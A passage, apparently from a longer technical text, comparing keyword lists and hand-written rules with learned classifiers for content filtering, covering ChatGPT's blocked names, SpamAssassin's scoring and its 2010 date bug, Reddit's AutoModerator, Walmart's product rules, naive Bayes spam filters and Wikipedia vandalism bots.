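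Like any filter, a keyword list can raise its recall by flagging more documents. If 2% of the documents had been about AI, a list that flagged 9.3% could have caught all of them, but its precision would have been at most 22%. That would be intolerable in email, where people would lose legitimate messages. Here the false positives did little harm, because the researchers replaced the removed documents by repeating others from the same corpus. Developers who want to keep more of the harmless text can have a classifier review whatever the list flags, as others have done with a blocklist of biology terms.

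The subject also suited a keyword list, because people who write about AI nearly always use a few predictable words, and the people who wrote these pages had no reason to avoid them. Someone who posts abuse on a platform that bans it has a reason to avoid predictable words, so the result is poor evidence that a longer list would work there.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

At the end of November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT found that it could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Users soon found other names with the same effect, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* listed six: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza.

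OpenAI had not published any such list, so users had to infer it from tests, as researchers had done with the secret lists of web filters. Two observations in particular pointed to a fixed list of names outside the language model:

- The error did not depend on the subject. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that it occurred wherever the name appeared in a conversation.
- The filter checked what ChatGPT wrote, as well as or instead of what users typed. When someone asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, the error still appeared, although the request did not contain the name.

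A contributor to the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* asked ChatGPT about Akhmed Chatayev, a Chechen militant who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. ChatGPT repeatedly wrote his real name, then broke off when it reached his aliases. A filter that matches a name regardless of the person would be expected to do this. However, this was only one trial, and another user replied that ChatGPT had recently stopped mid-sentence on an unrelated topic.

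Some users instead suspected a "glitch token", a fragment of text that rarely appeared in a model's training data and that the model handles erratically. Others in the thread objected that "David Mayer" is two common words and that glitch tokens had not produced this error message. Another theory was that OpenAI had blocked people whose work the *New York Times* cited in its copyright lawsuit against the company, since Turley and Zittrain were among them. 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit and got no errors.

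Within days ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still caused errors. This was further evidence of a list, because deleting one entry would have exactly this result, whereas retraining a model would be unlikely to restore only one name. OpenAI then confirmed part of the theory. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reported the company's statement that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection.

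Two reporters asked ChatGPT what had happened, but its answers didn't help. One answer was that it wasn't sure, and the other was that the cause might be "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". If the filter was a separate program, the model had no access to the filter's list.

The tests showed which names were on the list but not why they were there. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT generated about him, and about a month later, in 2023, a Techdirt reader noticed that his name caused an error. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how people could demand that OpenAI delete their data. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Zittrain said he had not asked for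 any block. Nobody had convincingly explained why Faber's name was on the list.

A block on a name also affects everyone who shares it. David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, spent his last years with frozen payments and disrupted travel because his name matched Chatayev's alias on a terrorism watch list. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block in ChatGPT.

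## Regular expressions and weighted rules

A keyword list can only catch the strings that its owner thought to write down. A regular expression is a compact pattern that matches many strings at once, so a single line can cover all 243 spellings of a five-letter word with three ways to type each letter. Here is a short one:

`20[1-9][0-9]`

In the regular expression `20[1-9][0-9]`, the first two characters match themselves, and each pair of square brackets matches one character from the range inside it. The pattern therefore matches the 90 strings from "2010" to "2099". People have to learn a few symbols, but they can then work out what a short pattern matches without running it.

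This pattern comes from SpamAssassin, a free email filter that Justin Mason first released in 2001. It was part of a test for messages with absurd future dates, and it went wrong when 2010 began.

### Points instead of a single match

SpamAssassin runs hundreds of tests on each message. A test that matches adds points to the message's score, or subtracts them if it looks for signs of legitimate mail. By default, the filter flags a message when the total reaches 5. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* gives 2.683 points to a test called DEAR_FRIEND and 3.799 to one called MILLION_USD in the simplest configuration. Neither test is enough on its own to flag a message, but together they add 6.482 points.

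People wrote the tests, but a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection, set the points. Sergeant's 2003 talk, *Internet Level Spam Detection and SpamAssassin 2.50*, showed it running on 1,015 tests and 7,011 messages already sorted into spam and harmless mail. The algorithm kept 50 candidate sets of points, measured the errors each set would make on the sorted mail, and in every round replaced 33 of the sets with altered or recombined versions. After 300 rounds, its measure of error had fallen by about two thirds.

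A summary from the run shows the filter catching 3,381 of 3,730 spam messages and wrongly flagging 13 of 3,281 harmless ones, for a recall of 90.6% and a precision of 99.6%. These figures probably overstate the filter's accuracy, because the program seems to have counted errors on the same mail it used to set the points. It also counted the 13 false positives as 756 units of error and the 349 missed spam messages as 1,052, so on average a false positive weighed about 19 times as much as a miss. The developers had to choose this relative weight because sorted mail can't determine it.

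The genetic algorithm took several hours. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, described a replacement that took about 15 seconds. It was a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, and it computes

f = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if test i matched the message and 0 if it did not, wᵢ is the weight of that test, and b is a constant called the bias. The program turns f into a number between 0 and 1,

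y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

and compares y with the right answer, which is 1 for spam and 0 for harmless mail. It then adjusts the weights of the tests that matched, in proportion to

E = y × (1 − y) × (right answer − y)

Suppose a spam message matches three tests and f is 0, so y is 0.5. E is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. With the default settings, the program doubles E and divides the result by four (the number of matching tests plus one), so each of the three weights rises by 0.0625. The program goes through the whole collection 15 times.

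The perceptron treats a message as spam when f is above zero. The bias is normally negative, because a message that matches no tests should count as harmless. Dividing by −b and multiplying by 5 then gives an equivalent condition:

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ > 5, where sᵢ = −5wᵢ / b

The sᵢ are SpamAssassin's points. SpamAssassin therefore does the same calculation as a simple learned classifier when it adds up the points and compares the total with 5. People chose what each test looks for, and the labelled mail determined how many points it is worth. From version 2.50, the filter also included a separate learned classifier that scored a message by its words. Its result counted as one more test, worth between −4 and +4 points. Seewald (2004) called this combination a hybrid system in *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning*.

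Reading a test does not show how many points it is worth. The score file gives many tests four values, one for each combination of online lookups and the word classifier being on or off. DRUGS_DIET, a test for mentions of diet drugs, is worth 2.660 points with both features off and 0.337 with both on, presumably because those features catch much of the same spam. Anyone can find out what the test matches, but explaining why it is worth 0.337 points would require the labelled mail.

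The developers limited the scores the program could assign. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *The SpamAssassin Challenge*, a test for spam must have a positive score, because spammers would otherwise learn to trigger it on purpose. No test should score more than 5, so that none can mark a message as spam by itself. Each test's maximum score is roughly proportional to how strongly the test indicates spam. An earlier talk, Apache SpamAssassin's *Evolving a Better Filter*, counted it as an advantage that the program would give crude tests low scores, "where they cannot do damage".

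This protection depends on new mail resembling the sorted mail. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes a collection of about a million messages that about seven people had sorted by hand. This took so much work that the project did not do it often.

### New Year 2010

The date-pattern test, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, searched each message's Date header because some spammers put a future date there to keep their mail at the top of the inbox. Hardly any legitimate mail from before 2010 would have matched, so the high score the program gave the test was reasonable.

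On 1 January 2010 every correctly dated email began to match. O'Shea (2010), in *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*, warned on the project's behalf that versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 were adding up to 3.6 points to it. Consider a legitimate message that already had 2.1 points, perhaps a newsletter with a lot of formatting:

2.1 + 3.6 = 5.7

On 31 December it would have passed with 2.9 points to spare. A day later the filter would have flagged it as spam.

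Adding 3.6 points to every message is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 5 to 1.4. Most legitimate mail would probably still have got through, since the average legitimate message in Sergeant's run scored −3.6. But many messages score between 1.4 and 5. One reader commenting on LWN's *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* (2010) reported that the fault had already affected two major German internet providers, and another said it explained recent false positives at their own provider.

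The developers had already corrected the pattern in the development version, but nobody had sent the correction to users. In Apache SpamAssassin's *revamp DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX rules* (2010), the project's record of the follow-up work, one developer says the fault was "already fixed 5 months ago". According to a commenter on LWN, someone had first noticed the fault more than a year before it took effect.

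The project released an update at about 19:00 UTC on 1 January, less than a day into the new year by that clock. Administrators who could not install it could disable the test by adding one line to a settings file:

`score FH_DATE_PAST_20XX 0`

They did not need to retrain anything or understand the other tests. SpamAssassin can list the tests that a message triggered, so the faulty one was easy to identify.

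People may not read a rule even when it is published in readable form. In 2003 Sergeant estimated that SpamAssassin had around 30 million users, and by 2010 any administrator could have opened the file and seen that the pattern would match the current year. The few people who did notice could not protect anyone until the correction reached users. Once the fault began to affect mail, though, it was quick to repair because the rule was legible. If a neural classifier had learned to treat "2010" as a sign of spam, its owners might have learned of the problem just as quickly from complaints, but they could not have fixed it by changing one line.

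Testing on old mail would not have revealed the fault, because the rule worked well on that mail. A commenter on LWN made the related point that date-dependent rules are hard to evaluate on archives because their results change with time.

The emergency patch only changed the pattern to `20[2-9][0-9]`, which would have failed in the same way in 2020. As a long-term fix, the developers tried comparing the date on a message with the time the mail server received it. In one day's results, a test for dates in the distant future matched 0.24% of spam and 0.0004% of harmless mail. They agreed to go ahead with new rules of this type but kept postponing the work to the next release. They could switch off a bad rule with one line, but replacing it properly required new scores, votes and spare time.

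### Volunteers who write their own rules

SpamAssassin's developers had a million sorted messages for testing a new rule, but the volunteers who moderate communities on Reddit, a discussion site, have usually had no such collection. Their main automatic tool is AutoModerator. Chad Birch, a moderator, developed it in 2013, and Reddit built it into the site in 2015. It removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, or 58.9% of all moderator removals that year. Moderators still depend on it. *Think about it like you’re a firefighter* (2025) lists AutoModerator and user reports as the two main ways that items reach their review queue.

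An AutoModerator rule consists of one or more checks and an action. Some checks search part of a post, such as the title, for listed words, phrases or regular expressions. Others test the age of the author's account or the number of user reports. The rule applies only if every check succeeds, and a moderator can reverse a check to make an exception. AutoModerator does not assign points, so a single matching rule can remove a post.

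For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reported that the interviewees came from some of the site's most popular communities, including ones about space and politics. A typical false positive from Automoderator was a post that quoted offensive language to discuss it, such as Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women. The user who posted it had to ask a moderator to restore it.

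Jhaver and colleagues concluded that moderators needed audit tools to help them tune their automatic filters. The moderators could read every rule, and had often written the rules, but they still could not easily see how the rules were working in practice.

In *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023), five Reddit moderators said they had no way to estimate a rule's effect before switching it on. Two of them used spare accounts to post made-up examples and see whether AutoModerator caught them. False positives were also hard to find afterwards, because a removed post disappears from the page and moderators have to search a log or wait for a complaint. One moderator said that AutoModerator occasionally caught comments in which he could not find the offending word.

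### Twenty moderators and 595 posts

Song and colleagues built ModSandbox to let moderators test rules on existing posts without affecting the live community. It highlights the posts that a rule matches, the matching words and the part of the rule that matched them. Moderators can also collect examples of posts that a rule should or should not catch. A learned language model then compares other posts with the examples that should be caught. It lists likely misses, starting with the unmatched posts most similar to those examples, and likely false positives, starting with the matched posts least similar to them.

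The researchers tested ModSandbox with 20 moderators and 595 posts from a Reddit community about careers in computing. The moderators wrote rules to find posts asking whether or how to get a computing job without a relevant degree in one task, and posts related to Covid-19 in the other. Everyone first made their best attempt with a basic system for browsing, sorting and searching the posts. Ten then revised their rules in ModSandbox, while the other ten tried again with the basic system.

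On the degree task, one moderator's first rules matched none of the 595 posts and another's matched 552 (93%). The range was nearly as wide among the ten moderators who had configured AutoModerator before, from 3 to 552 matches. One of these ten listed the words "change", "degree", "machine learning" and "worth", which matched 151 posts.

Some of this spread could be because people understood the task differently. The revisions are better evidence that people had misjudged their own rules. When the ModSandbox group could see what their rules matched, all ten changed the number of posts caught on the degree task. The six whose rules had matched more than 50 posts narrowed them, and the other four widened theirs. In the group that kept the basic system, seven of the ten ended with the same number as before, including the moderator whose rules matched nothing, and several in the group said they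 were already satisfied.

Song and colleagues also used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently the rules in each group flagged the same posts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Task and group | First try | Second try |
|---|---|---|
| Degree task, basic system twice | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Degree task, ModSandbox second | 0.037 | 0.156 |
| Covid task, basic system twice | 0.773 | 0.676 |
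| Covid task, ModSandbox second | 0.614 | 0.732 |

On the degree task, the moderators' first rules agreed barely better than chance, although all the moderators had the same instructions and three example posts. Agreement was much higher on the Covid task, where a few words identify most of the relevant posts. ModSandbox improved agreement on both tasks, but agreement on the degree task remained low, and its users' final rules still matched from 19 to 275 posts.

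The study does not report the precision or recall of anyone's rules. Song and colleagues hired two people to label the posts, but the two disagreed so often that their labels were not used to grade the rules. Moderators can also agree because they make the same mistake. The size of the improvement is uncertain as well, since each group had only ten people. But no single correct answer could be close to both 0 and 552, so that range is hard to dismiss.

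### Why companies kept writing rules

By this time most researchers had long since moved to learned classifiers, which had done better in measured comparisons with rule-based filters for spam and for vandalism on Wikipedia. Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013), in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, showed that companies had not followed. They studied entity extraction, the task of finding names of people, companies and other things in text. It is not content filtering, but developers face the same choice of method. The authors classified 177 research papers from 2003 to 2012 and 41 commercial products on the market in 2013:

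| Method | Research papers | All vendors | Large vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 3.5% | 45% | 67% |
| Hybrid | 21% | 22% | 17% |
| Machine learning only | 75% | 33% | 17% |

Chiticariu and colleagues worked for IBM, one of the large vendors that relied entirely on rules, and they classified products partly from the vendors' own literature, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. Still, the gap is too wide for a few misclassified products to explain. They also found that some researchers hid their rules behind terms such as "dependency restrictions" and "seed dictionaries", so researchers may have used more rules than they admitted.

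They argue that researchers and companies weighed the advantages and drawbacks of rules differently. Researchers measured precision and recall on a fixed set of labelled examples. For companies, what the system had to find could vary between customers, and some errors mattered far more than others. If a customer wanted full names without "Mr" or "Dr", an engineer could delete a few rules, whereas a learned system would need retraining. Researchers complained about the labour of writing rules but tended to overlook the labour of collecting labels and choosing a model. They also thought that rules offered nothing interesting to research, which gave academics, but not companies, a reason to avoid them.

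*Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan, Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes Chimera, a Walmart system that sorted millions of products into more than 5,000 types, such as "area rugs" and "rings", so that each appeared on the right page of the website. The business required at least 92% precision at all times. The first version used only learned classifiers and fell short. After analysts added rules, precision stayed at 92–93% over more than 16 million items, and recall improved.

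By March 2014 Chimera had 20,459 rules. Most used a regular expression to assign a product type. For example, one rule put any title matching `diamond.*trio sets?` under "rings". About a quarter of the rules ruled a type out. An analyst could write 30 to 50 simple rules a day, so at that rate the whole set would take one person roughly 400 to 700 days. Labelling was also slow, and the company had too few labelled examples to train a classifier for about 30% of the product types.

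Much of the case for rules at Walmart was that they were easier to repair than classifiers. If a new supplier described clothes in unfamiliar words and the system began to misfile them, someone had to stop the errors quickly. The first people to respond were usually analysts who could not program. They could find a bad rule and disable it with little effect on anything else, much as an email administrator could switch off SpamAssassin's date test. Correcting a classifier required a specialist, who might have moved to another project. The company also sometimes had to explain, for legal reasons, why it had put a product such as a medicine in a particular category.

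Walmart could tolerate missed items in a way that many content filters cannot. Chimera left a product unclassified when its confidence was low, and a team of people classified as many of these products as they could, starting with the most valuable. The company could therefore insist on precision and let recall improve over time. By contrast, an abusive post that no rule matches appears on the site. Walmart also used machine learning, and Suganthan and colleagues argue for using rules together with classifiers, so the company's experience is weak support for using rules alone.

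The rules became difficult to manage as they accumulated. One analyst might add a rule for `denim.*jeans?` without knowing that a colleague's rule for `jeans?` already covered it. Merging overlapping rules made the list shorter but errors harder to trace, because an analyst had to work out which part of a long pattern was wrong. A rule about motor oil began with two words for the kind of engine or vehicle and grew to 13. Finding such terms by hand often took hours.

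Nobody had a satisfactory way to check every rule. A random sample of labelled products can test the rules that match many items, but a rule about Christmas trees may match only a handful, and the sample will probably contain none of them. Checking 50 matches for each of the 20,459 rules would take about a million labels, more than the 852,000 labelled items Walmart used to train its classifiers.

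## Learned classifiers and how much more they catch

Walmart's analysts often spent hours finding the words for a single rule. A learned classifier finds such words by counting. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes trying both methods on his own email. He spent about six months writing rules. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives, but the last few per cent of spam was very hard to recognise, and stricter rules flagged more good mail. He then wrote a program that counted words, which missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no good ones, although he gives few details of the test.

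Graham's program used a variant of naive Bayes, a method that combines the evidence from each word as if the words were unrelated. Mehran Sahami and three colleagues had tested a naive Bayes spam filter in 1998, and Cormack and Lynam reworked their results in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*. In the most realistic trial, Sahami's team trained the filter on a year of one person's mail and ran it on the following week's. It caught 36 of 45 spam messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 good ones, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 92%.

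### Spam probabilities for single words

Graham's filter works in four steps:

1. It counts how often each word occurs in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 good ones.
2. It turns the counts for each word into a spam probability.
3. When a new message arrives, it picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5.
4. It combines those fifteen probabilities into one, and flags the message if the result is above 0.9.

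The probability for a single word is

p = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

where b is the number of times the word occurs in spam, B is the number of spam messages, and g and G are the same counts for good mail. Graham doubled g because he wanted fewer false positives. If a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 good ones, p is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. The program keeps every p between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no word counts as proof, and gives unfamiliar words 0.4.

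For three words with probabilities a, b and c, Graham gives the combining formula

abc / (abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c))

Suppose a message contains words with probabilities 0.99, 0.9 and 0.2. The first product is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1782, and the second is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0008. The combined probability is 0.1782 / 0.1790, or about 0.9955. The third word was evidence that the message was legitimate, but it was far too weak to outweigh the other two.

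The formula follows from Bayes' rule and two assumptions. One is that spam and good mail are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a message containing words x and y is spam as

P(x and y | spam) / (P(x and y | spam) + P(x and y | good))

where P(x and y | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain both words. The other assumption is the "naive" one: among spam messages, having one word makes the other no more or less likely, and the same holds among good messages. Each joint probability then becomes a product, such as P(x | spam) × P(y | spam), and dividing through turns the expression into Graham's formula for two words.

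*Learning Spam*, by Massey, Thomure and colleagues, calls the naive assumption wrong but surprisingly harmless. One of Graham's examples shows the problem. In his mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" had 0.99, and the formula gives a message with both words a probability of 99.97%. But messages that contain one of these words are presumably more likely to contain the other, so the second adds less evidence than the formula assumes. This rarely changes whether a message scores above the filter's 0.9 threshold, but it makes 99.97% unreliable as a literal probability.

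The formula is in effect a points system like SpamAssassin's. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, 0.9 means 9 to 1, and 0.2 means 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds gives 99 × 9 × ¼ ≈ 223 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.9955. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each word is in effect worth a number of points, in this case 4.6, 2.2 and −1.4. SpamAssassin's developers chose what to look for and let a program set the points, whereas with naive Bayes the program does both.

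### From a readable table to a neural network

Anyone can read Graham's table. "Madam" scores 0.99 because it never occurred in his good mail. So does "republic", mostly because of scams that claimed to come from Nigeria. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. Words such as "though", "tonight" and "apparently" counted as evidence against spam. The program found these entries without anyone supplying them, and Graham admits that it was much better at finding them than he had been.

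The table also lets people trace the filter's decisions. One spam message got through because it contained "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", each with a spam probability of 0.01. Graham writes about programming languages and has a friend called Morris. He could see at once why the filter had made this error, and that most other people's filters would not have made it.

In other respects the table is harder to audit than a short word list. It has an entry for every word that occurs often enough, and nobody chose the entries. Any word can raise or lower a message's score, so a reader cannot tell from one entry what will happen to the message. Graham also wanted each user to have their own table, fitted to their mail, which would make it harder for spammers to test messages in advance. Such a table would reveal a lot about the user's correspondence, so few outsiders would get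 to read it.

Graham also considered using pairs of words. In his mail, "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96, but he expected "special offers" to reach 0.99 and "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", to be 0.1 or less. Pairs would catch differences in meaning that single words miss, but they would need a much longer table. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, even ignoring order.

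A neural text classifier takes account of context without needing a list of word combinations. It splits a message into words or fragments of words, replaces each with a list of numbers, often several hundred, and passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero. In most modern designs, the sums mix the numbers for one word with those for the words around it. The last layer combines the results into a score. Training makes small corrections to the weights in every layer, as the perceptron did to SpamAssassin's points.

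Nobody can write an equivalent of Graham's table for such a network, because it doesn't give each word a fixed number of points. "Kill" may raise the score of "I will kill you" and hardly affect that of "kill the process and restart". The weights that produce this difference also help to process every other word. Deleting "kill" from a message and scoring it again shows only what the word contributed to that message.

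Other models fall between these extremes, and some are easier to read than others. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow from top to bottom. A random forest averages the answers of many trees, often hundreds. Each tree is readable, but the reason for a decision is spread across all of them.

### Eight months of one person's mail

Cormack and Lynam compared 11 variants of six popular spam filters on the same mail. They used all 49,086 messages that one person received from August 2003 to March 2004, of which 40,048 were spam and 9,038 were good. Each filter classified the messages one at a time in their original order and received the correct label only after classifying each one. Whenever a filter disagreed with a label, the recipient checked the message again, which removed many of the labelling errors that can distort such tests.

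The researchers could switch off either SpamAssassin's rules or its word classifier, which was based on Graham's ideas:

| SpamAssassin configuration | Spam missed | Good mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 3,802 (9.49%) | 17 (0.19%) |
| Word classifier only | 840 (2.10%) | 15 (0.17%) |
| Both, with the user's corrections | 605 (1.51%) | 6 (0.07%) |
| Both, without corrections | 2,999 (7.49%) | 6 (0.07%) |

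The rules and the word classifier flagged almost the same number of good messages, so their recall can be compared fairly. The rules caught 90.5% of the spam and the classifier caught 97.9%, which is 8% more in relative terms. With the classifier instead of the rules, the spam reaching X's inbox would have fallen from about 16 messages a day to between three and four. The classifier's ROC curve was also better than the rules' throughout, so the result did not depend on the choice of threshold.

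The filter that combined the rules and the classifier made fewer errors of each kind than either did alone. The rules flagged 17 good messages, nine of which were personal letters to X. The classifier flagged 15, including one such letter, and the combined filter flagged no personal letters.

Unlike the rules, the word classifier received a correct label after every message, which few users would have the patience to provide. Without those labels, the combined filter trained on its own rules' judgements and missed 7.49% of the spam, only slightly less than the rules alone. It improved with time, though, and Cormack and Lynam estimate that by the end of the eight months it was missing 2.67%, while the rules alone were missing 11.37%.

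The rules had started at 7.73% and got worse because spammers changed their messages while the rules stayed the same. In practice, SpamAssassin's developers released new versions, so an administrator who installed them might have done better. Some of the classifier's lead therefore came from being up to date, though staying current is a real advantage of a filter that learns from each day's mail.

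Learned filters did not always perform well. The other five filters had almost no hand-written rules. One of them, CRM114, missed only 0.99% of the spam but flagged 295 good messages, 17 times as many as SpamAssassin's rules did, and 135 of them were personal. Much of the difference among the better learned filters came from their default thresholds.

All the mail belonged to one person, X, and miss rates can evidently vary more between two people's mail than between two kinds of filter. Seewald tested the same version of SpamAssassin, 2.63, on his own mail at an Austrian research institute. With the default points and no word classifier, it missed 64.7% of his 1,011 test spam messages, nearly seven times the rate for X.

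Adding a word classifier that Seewald had trained on and off for six months reduced the missed spam to 9.5%. He then used a program to relearn the rules' points, retrained the word classifier on the messages misclassified under the new points, and relearned the points again. He did this separately for three colleagues, using their good mail, and the resulting filters missed between 1.5% and 2.7% of his test spam. They wrongly flagged 0.21%, 0.23% and 1.10% of the colleagues' mail. The 1.10% was only four messages, because that mailbox was small.

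Relearning the points left the rules as readable as before. In Seewald's tests on an earlier version of the task, keeping the filter readable reduced accuracy only slightly. Of the four learning methods he tried, linear regression made errors on 1.9% of the test messages and the best method on 1.2%, a difference of about eight messages. He chose linear regression mainly because SpamAssassin could use its results directly as a list of points.

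Learned spam filters continued to improve. *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement* (Lynam, 2009) describes an annual evaluation, founded by Lynam and Cormack, that produced new best filters in 2005, 2006 and 2007. One of the winning methods was a data compression model, which judges a message by how well it compresses alongside known spam and known good mail. Lynam then combined the entrants' filters and got better results than any reported for a single filter. By then, an administrator who wanted the best available filter would have had to give up a simple table of word probabilities.

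### Vandalism on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and some people insert insults or nonsense. By 2008 volunteers were running two programs, ClueBot and VoABot II, that automatically undid such edits. Both used lists of regular expressions. ClueBot gave points to obscenities and odd grammar, and undid an edit whose score passed a threshold.

Smets, Goethals and Verdonk (2008), in *Automatic Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia*, measured how much vandalism ClueBot and VoABot II caught in one hour of edits to the English Wikipedia on 1 March 2008. ClueBot undid 68 acts of vandalism and VoABot II undid 33, together about a third of the total. All 101 edits they undid were vandalism, so their measured precision was 100%, but a sample of this size with no errors is also consistent with a true precision of about 97%.

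The recall figure is less certain. Smets and colleagues counted an edit as vandalism if somebody had undone it and said so in a comment, so the total omits vandalism that nobody noticed. Over five hours, the bots undid 26% of the edits counted this way, although some of those edits were probably not vandalism.

The researchers then compared naive Bayes with their own copy of ClueBot's rules on the Simple English Wikipedia, a smaller version for people learning English. At a precision of about 61%, the rules caught 14.7% of the vandalism and naive Bayes caught 25.0%. Both worked from the text that an edit had changed, so extra information does not explain the difference. But ClueBot's author had written the rules for the English Wikipedia, and the copy lacked ClueBot's list of trusted users, which would have raised the copy's precision.

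*Wikipedia Vandalism Detection Through Machine Learning* (Mola Velasco, 2010) used 15,000 edits that people had labelled individually, 924 of them as vandalism. For each edit, a program computed 28 measurements, including its length, the share of capital letters, whether the editor was anonymous and how many words came from lists of obscenities, slang and other suspicious terms. A decision tree that used only the overall frequency of listed words had a precision of 76.2% and a recall of 35.3%. Using all 28 measurements raised precision to 77.3% and recall to 54.3%.

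Much of this gain probably came from using more information. Anonymous users made 87% of the vandal edits in the sample and 29% of the ordinary ones. A filter that flagged every anonymous edit would have had very low precision, but anonymity is useful when combined with other weak signs. Hand-written rules can combine such signs too, as ClueBot's did, but a learning program can weigh dozens of them at once.

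A random forest of 1,000 trees raised the precision to 86.1%, with a recall of 56.8%. It caught hardly any more vandalism than the single tree but produced far fewer false alarms, so in this case giving up a model that a person could follow step by step mostly improved precision.

Belani (2009), in *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia*, trained a classifier on a much larger collection of two million cases. At one threshold, its test results work out to 86% precision and 41% recall. But 43% of the test cases were vandalism, a much higher base rate than a bot would encounter. The cases were all anonymous edits, and about 16% of the anonymous edits in Mola Velasco's sample were vandalism. At that base rate, precision at the same threshold would be only about 62%, and recall at 86% precision would be well below 41%.

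### The gain at equal precision

Three of these tests compare rules or word lists with a learned classifier on similar material and at nearly the same precision:

| Test | Precision | Recall with rules or word lists | Recall with the learned classifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cormack and Lynam, email | 99.9% or more | 90.5% | 97.9% | 1.1 |
| Mola Velasco, English Wikipedia | 76–77% | 35.3% | 54.3% | 1.5 |
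| Smets and colleagues, Simple English Wikipedia | 61–62% | 14.7% | 25.0% | 1.7 |

The ratio is smallest for email because the rules already caught nine tenths of the spam, so no filter could have caught more than 1.1 times as much. On Wikipedia, the rules and word lists missed most of the vandalism, which left much more room for improvement, though the classifiers still missed nearly half of it or more.

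The evidence is thinnest at the precision an automatic bot needs. *Overview of the 1st International Competition on Wikipedia Vandalism Detection* (Potthast, Stein and Holfeld, 2010) describes a 2010 competition among nine learned detectors, which Mola Velasco's classifier won. The test set had 17,443 edits, 1,481 of them vandalism. With a strict threshold, the winner caught about 20% of the vandalism at nearly perfect precision, and none of the other eight matched that. The two rule-based bots had apparently caught a third. The samples and labelling methods differed, so this doesn't show that the rules were better. But the bots' results can't be compared directly with the classifier's 57% recall, which it reached at 86% precision.

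ClueBot's successor, ClueBot NG, is some evidence that learning could also help at high precision. According to *This machine kills trolls*, the bot feeds the results of several Bayesian classifiers and other measurements, about 300 inputs in all, into a neural network that produces one score. A developer of the bot wrote in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) that it caught over 50% of vandalism with a false positive rate of 0.25%.

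If 7.4% of edits are vandalism, as in the collection that Potthast and colleagues used, those figures imply a precision of about 94%. ClueBot NG caught roughly 50% more vandalism than the two older bots, but perhaps with lower precision. The figures came from the developer, and nobody had run the old rules on the same edits. One volunteer in the discussion read the 0.25% as a share of the edits the bot undid, which would make its precision 99.75%.

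The discussion also shows how the loss of legibility affected people. The developer said that most false positives were poor edits that resembled vandalism, but that ClueBot NG occasionally undid an edit with no such signs. The developer blamed the neural network for these cases and expected more training data to make them very rare. An editor whose work was undone for no visible reason could learn only that the score had been too high, whereas an administrator could find the line responsible when SpamAssassin's date test went wrong.

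Even a low false positive rate can affect many people. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, report about 142,000 edits a day to the English Wikipedia. At that volume, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.25% would wrongly undo around 330 edits a day, before any exemptions for trusted users. Halfaker and Geiger link Wikipedia's long decline in active editors partly to its quality control, which relied on classifiers and standard warning messages and made newcomers' first contact with the site less personal. Precision and recall don't measure this harm, because they count a mistake about a newcomer's edit the same as any other.

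The mail in these comparisons dates from 2003 and 2004 and the Wikipedia tests from 2008 to 2010, before text classifiers could build on language models already trained on huge collections of text. The comparisons are good evidence that word counts and decision trees could beat the rules of their day, but they probably understate what a classifier can catch now. More recent figures from large operators are harder to interpret. Google said in October 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day, but it did not give a false positive rate with this figure or say how much the rules in its system contributed.

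### Spending the gain on precision

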